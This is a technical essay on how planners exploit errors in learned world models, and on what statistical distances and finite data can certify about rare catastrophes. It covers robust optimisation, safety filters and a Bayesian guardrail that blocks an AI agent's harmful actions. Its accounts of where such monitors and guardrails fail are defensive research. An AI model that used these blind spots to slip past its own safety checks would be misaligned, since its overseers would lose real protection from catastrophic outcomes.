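Developers usually check a world model on recorded behaviour, such as the routes that delivery drones have actually flown. A planner then searches many possible plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted loss, which may be one that nobody has tried. A small error on the recorded routes is weak evidence that the model predicts that plan's loss accurately. Search also favours plans whose loss the model underestimates, and it leads into situations where nobody has checked the model.

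### Why search finds a model's errors

Suppose 100 plans all have a true loss of 10, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased, but the lowest of the 100 is about 7.5 on average. The planner therefore expects a loss of 7.5 and gets 10. With 10,000 plans, it expects about 6.1 and still gets 10. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and Kuhn and colleagues prove it in one line. If M(a) is an unbiased estimate of the true loss T(a) for every plan a, then

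E[ min over a of M(a) ] ≤ min over a of E[ M(a) ] = min over a of T(a)

The inequality holds because the minimum on the left can pick a different plan each time the errors change.

The curse only causes disappointment here, since all the plans are equally good. It does harm when the plans with the largest errors are also bad. Suppose a model's predictions are nearly exact except for one plan in a million, where it predicts a very low loss but the plan ends in a crash. A check of 10,000 random plans has a 99% chance of missing all such plans. A planner that compares ten million plans will almost certainly find some of them and choose one.

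*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with published world models. In the main test, the planner has to steer through a door between two rooms. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more that resemble those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the simulator after every round. The plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while its predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round. They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved in at least one round, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

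The model's predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Limiting each action to the range in the training data helped in the two-room task, but not in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. There, the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Adding a small separate network that infers actions from the predicted states did work. Penalising plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%.

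Developers can also look for the model's errors during training, before using it for planning. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) makes small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, and trains the model on the results. This makes planning more stable, but small changes to recorded data can't produce examples of plans that are unlike anything in the data.

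### Which policies the guarantee covers

A bound on a model's error may hold for one policy, for every policy, or for whichever policy the planner chooses.

A bound for one policy is the cheapest, because running that policy produces the relevant data. It says little about other policies, even similar ones. Suppose each step's loss is at most 1 and a new policy departs from the tested one with probability at most d in any situation. *Dual-Frontier* shows that over H steps, the bound on the error can grow by

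d × H(H + 1)(H + 2) / 6

With d = 0.01, this bound is 2.2 over 10 steps and 15.4 over 20 steps. The largest possible losses are 10 and 20, respectively. If the new policy takes an action that never occurs in the tests, there may be no useful bound.

A bound that holds for every policy applies whichever one the planner chooses, but it requires the model to be accurate even about actions that no sensible policy would take. Even such a model will rank some policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers sets of policies that can vary continuously, such as all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. On these sets, some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders under the model and in reality, unless the two rankings are identical or one of them rates all policies the same. This remains true when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

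Most of these reversals may be tiny, so the paper also examines when a model can reverse a pair by more than ε, meaning that one policy is truly better by more than ε but the model predicts that the other is better by more than ε. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible if its error is at most ε for every policy. Combined with Lobel and Parr's tight bound on errors over time, this gives a safe planning horizon of roughly √(ε/e) steps, where e is the one-step total variation distance (TV) and the horizon is measured by 1/(1 − γ). With e = 0.001 and ε = 1, the exact figure is 32.6 steps.

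Safety, unlike low regret, only requires the bound to hold for the chosen policy. But the choice depends on the model's errors, so a developer needs either a bound that holds for every policy or a new test after the search ends. The new test works only once, because a planner that searches again each time a plan fails is also selecting for plans that pass by luck.

### Which errors change a plan's value

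One-step errors differ greatly in how much they matter. The earlier formula from *Dual-Frontier* for discounted losses has a version for a fixed number of steps:

true loss − predicted loss = Σ over steps of E[ (c − ĉ) + (E_P[V] − E_Q[V]) ]

Here c and ĉ are the true and predicted losses at that step, P and Q are the true and predicted distributions of the next state, and V is the model's predicted loss from the next state onwards. The outer average is over the situations the policy reaches in reality.

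To see why this is exact, suppose the first t steps follow reality and the model predicts the rest. The total equals the model's prediction when t = 0 and the true value when t is at its maximum. Raising t by one replaces a predicted step with a real one and changes the total by exactly the corresponding term in the sum, so the terms add up to the full difference between the prediction and the truth.

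So for a given policy and step, the only error about the next state that matters is the error in the average of a single test function, V. *Dual-Frontier* uses two small constructions to show how far this can be from TV. In the first, two actions can each lead to success:

| | True chance of success | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Action 2 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

The total variation distance (TV) is at most 0.01, but the model ranks the actions in the wrong order. The same can happen for any positive TV, however small, if the actions are close enough in value. In the second construction, the next state has two parts. One records success, and the other is an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of an indicator light. The model predicts the success part correctly but always predicts a green light when the real one is red. TV is 1, its maximum, but the model still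 gives the exact value of every policy.

The reversed ranking in the first construction does little harm, because choosing action 2 loses only 0.005 of the value of success, well within the 2e rule. A reversed ranking is dangerous only if the two actions differ greatly in true loss. This can happen even when the TV distance is small, if the stakes are very high or the errors add up over many steps.

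### What a failure can't show

*Dual-Frontier* proves that when a plan fails, a record of past behaviour may not be enough to tell whether the model was wrong or the planner used it badly. In its example (with valves added here), a planner has to open one of three valves. The model predicts that all three will fail. The planner only ever considers valves 1 and 2, and opens valve 1 if they tie. Valve 1 does fail every time, but valve 3 would have worked.

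If valve 2 works, the model caused the loss, since a correct model would have led the planner to open that valve; if it fails, the planner caused the loss by never considering valve 3. The record is the same in both cases, with valve 1 failing repeatedly, exactly as the model predicted, so more of the same data would not help. Any estimate from this record of how much of the loss the planner caused can be off by at least half the total loss. Trying valve 2 would distinguish the two cases.

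Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study the same blind spot in a world that changes after developers have fitted the simulator. A shop that sells out doesn't learn whether it would have sold more with more stock. If demand changes in a way that only larger orders would reveal, updating the simulator with the shop's own sales may never correct it. Parikh and colleagues prove that finding such changes requires someone to take an action that looks worse and may be worse. They suggest experimenting on a sample of shops or machines for a limited time, with a cap on the expected loss. This is sensible for stock orders, but even one trial may be too dangerous when the untried action might cause a catastrophe.

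### When to follow the model

*Dual-Frontier* proposes a gate for deciding when an agent should act on its world model. The agent has a reference behaviour, and the model suggests a change. The agent makes the change only if

predicted improvement − bound on model error − estimation error > 0

If the predicted improvement is promising but too small to pass the gate, the agent collects evidence about that comparison. If the error bounds hold in every situation the agent may face, the gate never lowers the expected return, even when the agent replans at every step.

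The researchers tested a version of the gate on language models that call software functions. The agent chose a call, and a second language model, Qwen-AgentWorld, served as the world model and proposed a revision with its predicted consequences. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks:

| | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% |
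| Always follow the world model | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| Follow it when confident | 35.1% | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Gate | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

Always following the world model helped slightly on two benchmarks but severely hurt performance on BFCL v4, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Relying on confidence was also much worse there than ignoring the world model. The gate did best on all three benchmarks, and the pattern was similar for a second agent, Qwen3-8B.

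This is good evidence that a model can be worth following in some decisions and not in others, but weaker evidence about safety. The practical version of the gate calibrates its error bound on earlier requests, which limits how often a harmful change gets through but not how much harm it does. The guarantee also concerns the expected return, so a catastrophe counts only to the extent that it lowers the return.

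### Distances defined by the decision

If only some errors affect a decision, why not define the distance by the decision itself? Suppose a harbour master decides whether a ferry sails. Staying in port costs 10, and waves above 6 m would cause damage of 1,000. Sailing is therefore the better choice if the probability of such waves is below 1%. Here are two invented days:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
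| True waves | 4 m | 5.9 m (98%) or 6.1 m (2%) |
| Forecast | 1 m | 5.9 m |
| W1 | 3 m | 0.004 m |
| Best choice by the forecast | sail | sail |
| Best choice in reality | sail | stay |
| Regret | 0 | 10 |

Although Monday's forecast is 750 times further from the true distribution in Wasserstein distance than Tuesday's almost perfect one, only Monday's leads to the right choice.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a similar example with two roads. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather. Adding 5 to the second road's cost whenever it is already the worse choice produces a large KL divergence and Wasserstein distance but changes no decision. A line that fits the cost data badly can also lead to better choices than one that fits well, because it crosses 1 where the true cost does.

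In reinforcement learning, value-aware model learning trains a model to reduce the errors that affect predicted value, instead of all errors equally. In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues described the value equivalence principle, under which two models are equivalent if a planner would update its value estimates the same way with either one. MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, planned with a model of this kind. Such a model has to predict what matters for the score, but not what the board or screen will look like.

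**H-divergence.** Let H(P) be the lowest average loss that any single choice achieves under P. As *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) explains, H-divergence treats two distributions as different if the best choice does worse on their mixture than on each one separately. One version is

H( (P + Q)/2 ) − ( H(P) + H(Q) ) / 2

The divergence is zero exactly when some choice is best under both distributions, as on Monday. On Tuesday, damaging waves have a 1% probability under the mixture, so the best choice has an expected loss of 10 and the divergence is 10 − (10 + 0)/2 = 5.

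But H-divergence doesn't limit the regret of someone who trusts the forecast. Suppose that on Wednesday the forecast rules out waves above 6 m when they are in fact certain. The ferry sails and the regret is 990, but the divergence is again 5. The divergence is small because staying in port would lose little under either distribution, even though the harbour master doesn't choose to stay.

**Decision-focused optimal transport.** Liu and Liu keep the Wasserstein idea of pairing predicted outcomes with real ones, but replace the ground metric with regret, the extra loss from choosing as if the prediction x were true and then facing the outcome y. The lowest average regret over all possible pairings is an optimistic distance, and the highest is a robust distance. The robust distance is the natural choice for safety if nobody knows which predictions go with which outcomes. Their theory covers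 decisions whose loss is linear in the uncertain quantities, such as choosing the shortest route, so it doesn't directly apply to the ferry's threshold.

**Policy-aware simulators.** In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) define a simulator's error as the largest gap between a policy's true and predicted value, over all policies of interest. This error is the e in the 2e rule. They train the simulator in a game against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest gap. Finding that policy is a standard reinforcement learning problem in which the reward for each step is the simulator's error at that step. In their control experiments, this training reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation did nearly as well as possible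 in the real environment.

Dann and colleagues also explain why a weaker standard fails. A simulator could give the right value for the best policy and wrong values for all the others. It would then predict how well an ideal planner could do, but a real planner might pick a policy whose value the simulator overestimates.

### Harms that the loss leaves out

A distance based on one loss function doesn't measure anything that the function leaves out. Suppose the ferry carries drums of chemicals on deck, and waves above 3 m wash them into the sea. The harbour master's loss function doesn't include such spills. Monday's forecast of 1 m then has zero regret and zero H-divergence, even though it gave no warning of a spill that happened. A Wasserstein distance of 3 m would at least have given someone a reason to investigate.

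Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is perfect by their standard, because the static never affects the reward. Omitting static is sensible, but a simulator could also omit a fire warning on the screen and still be perfect by this standard if the warning didn't affect the reward.

When the right loss is uncertain, the best approach is to require accuracy for a whole class of losses. A developer who is unsure how to weigh damage, spills and delays can require a small error for each separately, or for every weighting within some range. The wider the class, the closer the requirement comes to a bound on total variation or Wasserstein-1 distance. A decision-based distance is therefore an integral probability metric with a small class of test functions, or something weaker. It is easier to satisfy because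 it assumes that someone has listed the harms.

Decision calibration requires that, for each loss function in a given class, people who choose the best action according to a series of forecasts suffer the average loss that the forecasts predict. This prevents losses from being systematically higher than predicted, but errors on different days can cancel out. Suppose the forecast gives damaging waves a probability of 0.5% on each of 1,000 days, when they are certain on five stormy days and impossible on the rest. The ferry sails every day, including the five stormy ones. Its average loss is 5, as predicted, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for this decision.

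### Choosing for the worst case

A planner can also allow for the distance when it chooses. Distributionally robust optimisation, which Kuhn and colleagues set out for the Wasserstein distance, takes four steps:

1. Start from the predicted distribution Q for each plan.
2. Choose a distance and a radius, and consider every distribution within that radius of Q.
3. Find the highest average loss that any of these distributions gives the plan.
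4. Choose the plan for which this worst-case loss is lowest.

If P is within the radius for the chosen plan, the true average loss can't exceed the worst-case figure. The planner is therefore no longer subject to the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen plan turns out worse on average than predicted.

The choice of distance can change which plan ranks first. In an invented example, a drone can fly through a narrow gap or take a wide route, and a collision costs its operator 1,000. The model predicts a clearance of exactly 0.1 m in the gap. On the wide route, it predicts 5 m, with a 0.001 probability that a gust causes a collision.

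| | Narrow gap | Wide route |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case, KL(P‖Q) up to 0.01 nats | 0 | 8.2 |
| Worst case, TV up to 0.01 | 10 | 11 |
| Worst case, W1 up to 0.01 m | 100 | 3 |

Only the Wasserstein version avoids the gap. As in the variational bound, the worst distribution within a KL radius multiplies Q's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the factor for general f-divergences, and for chi-squared it grows linearly. Multiplication leaves a zero probability at zero, so a collision that the model rules out stays ruled out. Kuhn and colleagues also criticize KL balls for ignoring "black swans" missing from the model. TV does allow new outcomes, but it ignores how far they are from the predicted ones, so it treats a predicted clearance of 10 cm the same as one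 of 5 m.

An outcome "pops", in the terminology of *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, when the model rules it out but the worst distribution includes it. Popping is welcome when the model has overlooked a danger, but it can also produce absurd worst cases. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares worst cases for a shop that doesn't know its demand, and finds the Wasserstein ones more realistic than those from KL with Q first. But if the model mainly errs by underestimating the chance of gusts by some factor, a ratio-based distance describes the error better than W1. The earlier comparison of worst-case tails also showed that W1 can be the less cautious choice for extreme losses.

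Caution can add to the loss, by an amount that depends on the radius. Suppose the drone can also stay on the ground, for a loss of 10. Under the Wasserstein rule, the best plan is to fly through the gap if the radius is below about 0.1 mm, take the wide route if it is between that and 4.5 cm, and stay on the ground if it is larger. If the model is right, an operator who assumes a radius of 5 cm keeps the drone on the ground and takes a needless loss of 10 per delivery. An operator who assumes 0.05 mm when the true distance is 1 cm sends the drone through the gap, where the average loss could be as high as 100.

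If the slope of a plan's loss is at most L, the earlier Wasserstein guarantee keeps the plan's worst-case loss within L × w of its predicted loss, where w is the radius. Suppose the ordinary planner picks plan m and the best plan is b, with slope limits L_m and L_b. The ordinary planner's regret is at most (L_m + L_b) × w, and m's loss may be extremely sensitive to small errors. The robust planner's regret is at most 2 × L_b × w, which depends on the slope limit of the best plan but not on that of the plan it picks. The robust planner chooses a sensitive plan only if its predicted loss is low enough to justify the risk.

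### Correcting a safety estimate during use

A fixed radius is too large when the model is accurate and too small when conditions change. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust the radius while a robot is running. Their robot has a safety filter, which replaces a planned action with a safer one if the predicted safety value is too low. The safety value estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Because the system learns this value inside its world model, errors in the model can make the value too optimistic.

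At each step, the method compares the predicted latent state with the one the system infers from its cameras. It uses recent errors to set a radius, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. The radius works like the safety margin for the W-infinity distance, except that it grows and shrinks with the model's recent errors.

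In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One competing filter relies on disagreement among several models, but the models all made similar wrong predictions, so the car crashed. The new filter detected the rising prediction error and steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing method saved half as many otherwise failing throws as the new filter did. In a simulated task with the arm, the new filter's added caution meant the robot left the job unfinished more often. One competitor had even fewer failures under changed conditions, but it left the job unfinished more often than the new filter did.

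The method's theorem limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often accidents happen. With the simulated arm's settings, and with probability at least 95%, the fraction of steps with such errors is at most 0.3 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, that allows 47 such errors, and any one of them could lead to an accident. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter changes what the robot does. Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It can help on a slippery road, where the model's error becomes visible in the first metres, but not if the first visible error is the catastrophe itself.

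## What finite data can show about the distance

Every guarantee so far has assumed a radius, which someone has to establish. An overseer can usually look up the model's probabilities, but learns about the true distribution P only from a sample of recorded outcomes. A large enough sample shows how far the model is from P under some distances, but no finite sample is enough under others.

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, define three things a sample may allow. A score, in their terms, is any rule that turns a model and a sample into a number. Pick an error ε and a small failure probability δ. A distance is

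- estimable if some score comes within ε of the true distance
- strongly evaluable if, for any two models, the one with the better score is at most ε further from P than the other
- weakly evaluable if, for some fixed factor c, the one with the better score is at most c times as far from P as the other, plus ε.

Each of these has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ once the sample is large enough, and the required size can't depend on the unknown P. Every estimable distance is also strongly evaluable. A certified radius requires an estimate, because two models can be ranked correctly even when both are dangerously wrong.

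### Simple tests

For a single test function with values between 0 and 1, such as one that equals 1 if the drone was lost and 0 otherwise, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error. The average over n independent samples differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). About 18,400 samples are therefore enough to estimate the true average to within 0.01 with at least 95% probability. For a list of 100 hazards, allowing each estimate a hundredth of the 5% failure probability gives the same guarantee for all of them at once, and the sample only has to grow to about 41,500.

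Infinite classes of tests can be manageable too. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no tests is the largest number of outcomes that the tests can split into yes and no in every possible way. Tests of the form "the clearance is at most t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such test says yes to the larger of two clearances and no to the smaller. If the VC dimension d is finite, Aiyer and colleagues show that the integral probability metric (IPM) for the class is estimable with a sample of the order of

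( d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

On n outcomes, a class of tests with VC dimension d can produce only about n^d different patterns of answers, so the class behaves like a finite list of tests. An overseer can therefore measure the Kolmogorov distance, or the gap on a list of hazards, with a realistic amount of data. A similar result holds for tests that return numbers between 0 and 1, using a dimension that ignores differences below a chosen margin.

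The limit on the size of the numbers is essential. A loss of 10¹² with a probability of one in a million adds a million to the average loss, but 99% of the time, 10,000 samples won't include it. Aiyer and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that if a test function has no maximum, even the error in its average isn't weakly evaluable.

### Ranking by total variation

Total variation (TV) uses every possible event as a test, so its VC dimension is infinite when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a model treats N outcomes as equally likely. TV is 0 if the model is right, and 0.5 if only a random half of the outcomes can happen, all equally likely. Samples from these two cases look alike until some outcome appears twice, which takes roughly √N samples. An outcome made up of 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ possible values, so the first repeat would take around 10¹⁵ samples.

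Ranking two models is much easier. Let A be the set of outcomes to which model Q₁ gives more probability than model Q₂. The models' probabilities for A differ by exactly the TV between them. Record how often A happens, and prefer the model whose probability for A is closer to that frequency. If this is Q₁, then apart from sampling error

TV(P, Q₁) ≤ TV(P, Q₂) + TV(Q₁, Q₂)

TV(Q₁, Q₂) = | Q₁(A) − Q₂(A) | ≤ 2 | P(A) − Q₂(A) | ≤ 2 TV(P, Q₂)

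Together these give TV(P, Q₁) ≤ 3 TV(P, Q₂). The method needs an accurate frequency for only one event, so the sample size doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. Aiyer and colleagues prove that the factor of 3 holds for any class of tests with values between 0 and 1, using a method that Olivier Bousquet, Daniel Kane and Shay Moran published in 2019. Bousquet, Kane and Moran had shown that for TV, no method can guarantee a smaller factor, even with only two models to choose from.

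This helps a developer choose between two models, but it doesn't certify a radius. If the rejected model has a TV of 0.3, the chosen one could have a TV of 0.9.

### Why ratios defeat any sample

For the KL and Rényi divergences, even a rough ranking is impossible. Suppose two models agree about everything except two outcomes that nobody has ever seen:

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
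| x | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| y | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²¹ |

One of the models is exactly right, so its divergence from P is zero. The other has a Rényi divergence of 6.9 at order 2. With probability 99.9%, a million samples contain neither x nor y, and then no score can identify the correct model more reliably than a coin toss. If x and y are less probable, the same problem occurs with larger samples. Aiyer and colleagues prove this for every order above 1 and for KL, though for KL the underestimate must be far more extreme.

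Developers routinely use log loss to compare models by KL. This works if both models give every outcome some minimum probability, because the log loss then has a maximum and the unknown entropy of P cancels in the comparison. But each model's KL remains unknown. In the example with N equally likely outcomes, the model's log loss is log N in both worlds, although its KL is 0 in one and 0.69 nats in the other.

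Ignoring how large the ratios are doesn't help either. The coverage profile is the total true probability of outcomes that are at least N times as likely as the model predicts. It resembles the exceptions in the mixed guarantee from differential privacy. Aiyer and colleagues show that it isn't weakly evaluable, because a tiny change in P can move a common outcome across the threshold. They restore evaluability with two assumptions: every possible outcome has a probability of at least γ, and no ratio lies within some margin of N. Suppose γ is one in a billion, N is 10 and the margin is 5. By their formula, evaluation then requires about 680 billion samples, in which an outcome with probability γ would occur about 680 times, so the result doesn't help when that outcome is a catastrophe.

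### Wasserstein distance and dimension

A sample is itself a distribution, with probability 1/n on each recorded outcome. By the triangle inequality, the W1 between P and Q is at most the W1 from Q to the sample, which the overseer can compute, plus the W1 from the sample to P. The second part shrinks as the sample grows, at a speed that depends on the number of dimensions. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, gives explicit bounds on its expected value. These are for outcomes in a cube with sides of length 1, with the largest difference in any coordinate as the ground metric:

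| Dimensions | Bound on expected W1 | Samples for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 / n^(1/2) | 59,000 |
| 3 | 3.72 / n^(1/3) | 51 million |
| 5 | 2.09 / n^(1/5) | 400 billion |
| 9 | 1.82 / n^(1/9) | 2 × 10²⁰ |

*Statistical Optimal Transport* (2024) proves that this rate cannot be improved in general, and *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains why. In many dimensions, small balls drawn around the sample points cover very little of the space, so most of P's probability lies outside them and has to travel at least the radius of a ball. For outcomes spread evenly over a 100-dimensional cube, this argument shows that W1 is at least 0.2 after a billion samples. The same limit applies to any list of a billion scenarios, however carefully chosen.

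Convergence may be faster on real data. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of P. A camera image has millions of pixels, but if only the positions of four objects vary, the images lie in a space of far fewer dimensions. An overseer who relies on this needs reason to believe that the unseen images lie in the same space.

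*Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples* (2025) suggests another option, a distance that gives less weight to fine detail. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is an example. With a kernel between 0 and 1, the expected MMD between the sample and P is at most 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so with 10,000 samples it is at most 0.01. But rare catastrophes barely change MMD, so a value of 0.01 is almost no evidence about them.

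Even in one dimension, using W1 to certify a small risk takes a great many runs. RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000 required a W1 of at most 25 micrometres when every simulated run passed a metre away. If clearances vary over a range of one metre, Fournier's bound falls to 25 micrometres only after about 9 billion runs, and a sharper constant would still require hundreds of millions. Counting collisions directly would take far fewer runs.

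### No catastrophe in n trials

If a catastrophe has true probability p in each trial, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a catastrophe, 3/n is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. Reaching RobotCorp's limit requires 120,000 trials without a catastrophe, and reaching a bound of one in a billion requires three billion.

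*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred, the report's formula for tests with failures would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

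That only shows the rate is below a benchmark. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

The rates of common failures are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches that rate with about 4 million injury-free miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has since found that Waymo's fleet, the successor to Google's, crashes less often than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). It also notes that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

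The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. A major software update restarts the count of trials unless someone can show that the update doesn't affect the risk. The count also restarts when a planner chooses a new plan.

### The conflict

Choosing another distance doesn't avoid the 3/n limit. If the catastrophe has probability 3/n per trial, n trials will all be clean about 5% of the time, and they may be identical to trials from a world where the catastrophe is impossible. So any method that certifies a probability below 3/n from n clean trials alone will be wrong at least that often when the true probability is 3/n.

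A bound on the ratio of true to predicted probability must hold for every event at once. To show that a single event is at most ten times as likely as a model's prediction of one in a billion, an overseer needs 300 million trials in which the event doesn't occur. Bounding max-divergence requires showing this kind of limit even for the least likely event the model can describe, whose probability may be 10⁻³⁰ or less. TV over a short list of outcomes and W1 in a few dimensions can be measured from n trials, but with errors of around 1/√n or more, far above the radii that protect against rare catastrophes.

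So data alone can't show that the predicted and true distributions are close under the distances that limit errors in the probabilities of rare events. A guarantee about a one-in-a-billion catastrophe requires an added assumption, and three kinds are common.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory uses large outcomes that have happened to estimate the probability of larger ones that haven't. For most common distributions, the amount by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

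probability that the excess is above y ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail with a hard maximum.

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 independent daily readings of a river's level. On 100 days it rose above 3 m, by 0.2 m on average, and the flood wall is 6 m high. If the tail's shape parameter ξ is 0, the chance that the river overtops the wall on a given day is 3 in a billion. If ξ is 0.1, the chance is 5.5 in 10 million, 180 times higher. If ξ is −0.1, the river can never rise above 5.2 m. With only 100 high readings, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data are consistent with all three values.

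This is still a large improvement on counting floods. Even a ξ of 0.2, two standard errors above zero, gives about 4 in a million, while the 3/n rule gives 3 in 10,000. But the method assumes that the process behind ordinary high water also produces the worst floods. If the real danger is a dam bursting upstream, readings from days when the dam held don't show how likely it is to burst. The method also needs a quantity that changes steadily as the catastrophe gets closer, such as water level or clearance, and many failures of software or of an AI system's judgement have no such quantity.

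### Knowing how the system is built

Suppose a reactor can overheat only if three independent safeguards fail at once. If each fails at most once in a thousand demands, the probability that all three fail is at most one in a billion. An overseer can be 95% confident in all three limits together after about 4,100 tests of each safeguard without a failure. This takes about 12,300 tests in total, instead of the three billion needed to establish the one-in-a-billion limit by testing for joint failure directly.

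Testing the safeguards separately takes fewer trials only because their failures are assumed to be independent. If a power cut has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling all three, the claimed failure probability is wrong by a factor of 1,000, and separate tests would never reveal the error. Ruling out such common causes by testing would again take billions of trials, so the engineer has to rule them out by understanding the design. Kalra and Paddock point out that this works for car parts such as air bags, which are simple and have well-defined operating conditions that a laboratory can recreate. A self-driving car has to handle whatever happens on the road, and a laboratory can't recreate all of those conditions.

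Physical limits work similarly. In the earlier example, the limit on how fast a pedestrian can run bounded the largest possible error without any trials of that plan. We rarely know of such limits on the errors of learned world models.

### A cautious but plausible theory

The Bayesian approach puts its assumption in the prior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. Like the Bayesian predictor described earlier, it weighs a countable list of theories about the world, one of them true. Each theory gives its own probability of harm for the proposed action. An invented example with three theories:

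| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The ordinary Bayesian prediction is the sum of the products, about 0.028. If theory B is true, that is seven times too low. Using the highest figure on the list, 0.90, would be safe, but if the list is long, almost any action will be dangerous under some theory on it. Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

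Their first bound, for independent samples from a fixed distribution, is the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. Here that theory is B, so the bound is 0.20. They prove that after some finite number of observations, the bound is never below the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The chosen theory then has a product at least as large as the true theory's and a weight no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

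Nobody can tell when that point has arrived, though, and for rare events it may take a very long time to reach. Suppose the true theory gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million per trial, a rival gives it one in a billion, and they otherwise agree. Every trial before the first catastrophe slightly favours the rival. The expected evidence for the true theory, averaged over all outcomes, is the KL divergence between them, about 0.000006 nats per trial.

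### Data that change over time

The second bound does not assume independent samples and holds from the start. To compute it, we rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the theories we keep. In the example, α = 0.05 keeps A and B, so the bound is 0.20. Lowering α to 0.005 also keeps C, which raises the bound to 0.90.

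If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever, and the bound holds at every step. The proof treats one over the true theory's weight like the price of a share. On average this price never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The true theory's weight therefore stays above δ times its prior weight with probability at least 1 − δ. (A simpler version keeps all theories and divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior weight, but the result is often above 1.)

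In the earlier dam example, only the true theory, one of a million with equal weight, predicted the failure. With α below one in 20 million, the guardrail keeps that theory and reports the danger in time. But if other theories on the list predict failures on other days, it also gives a false alarm on each of those days.

A guarantee of one in a billion is even harder to get, because the bound can fail with probability δ, which would also have to be below one in a billion. Even with only 1,024 equally weighted theories, α would then have to be below 10⁻¹², and almost any theory that the data don't clearly contradict would stay in the set.

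### The exploding bandit

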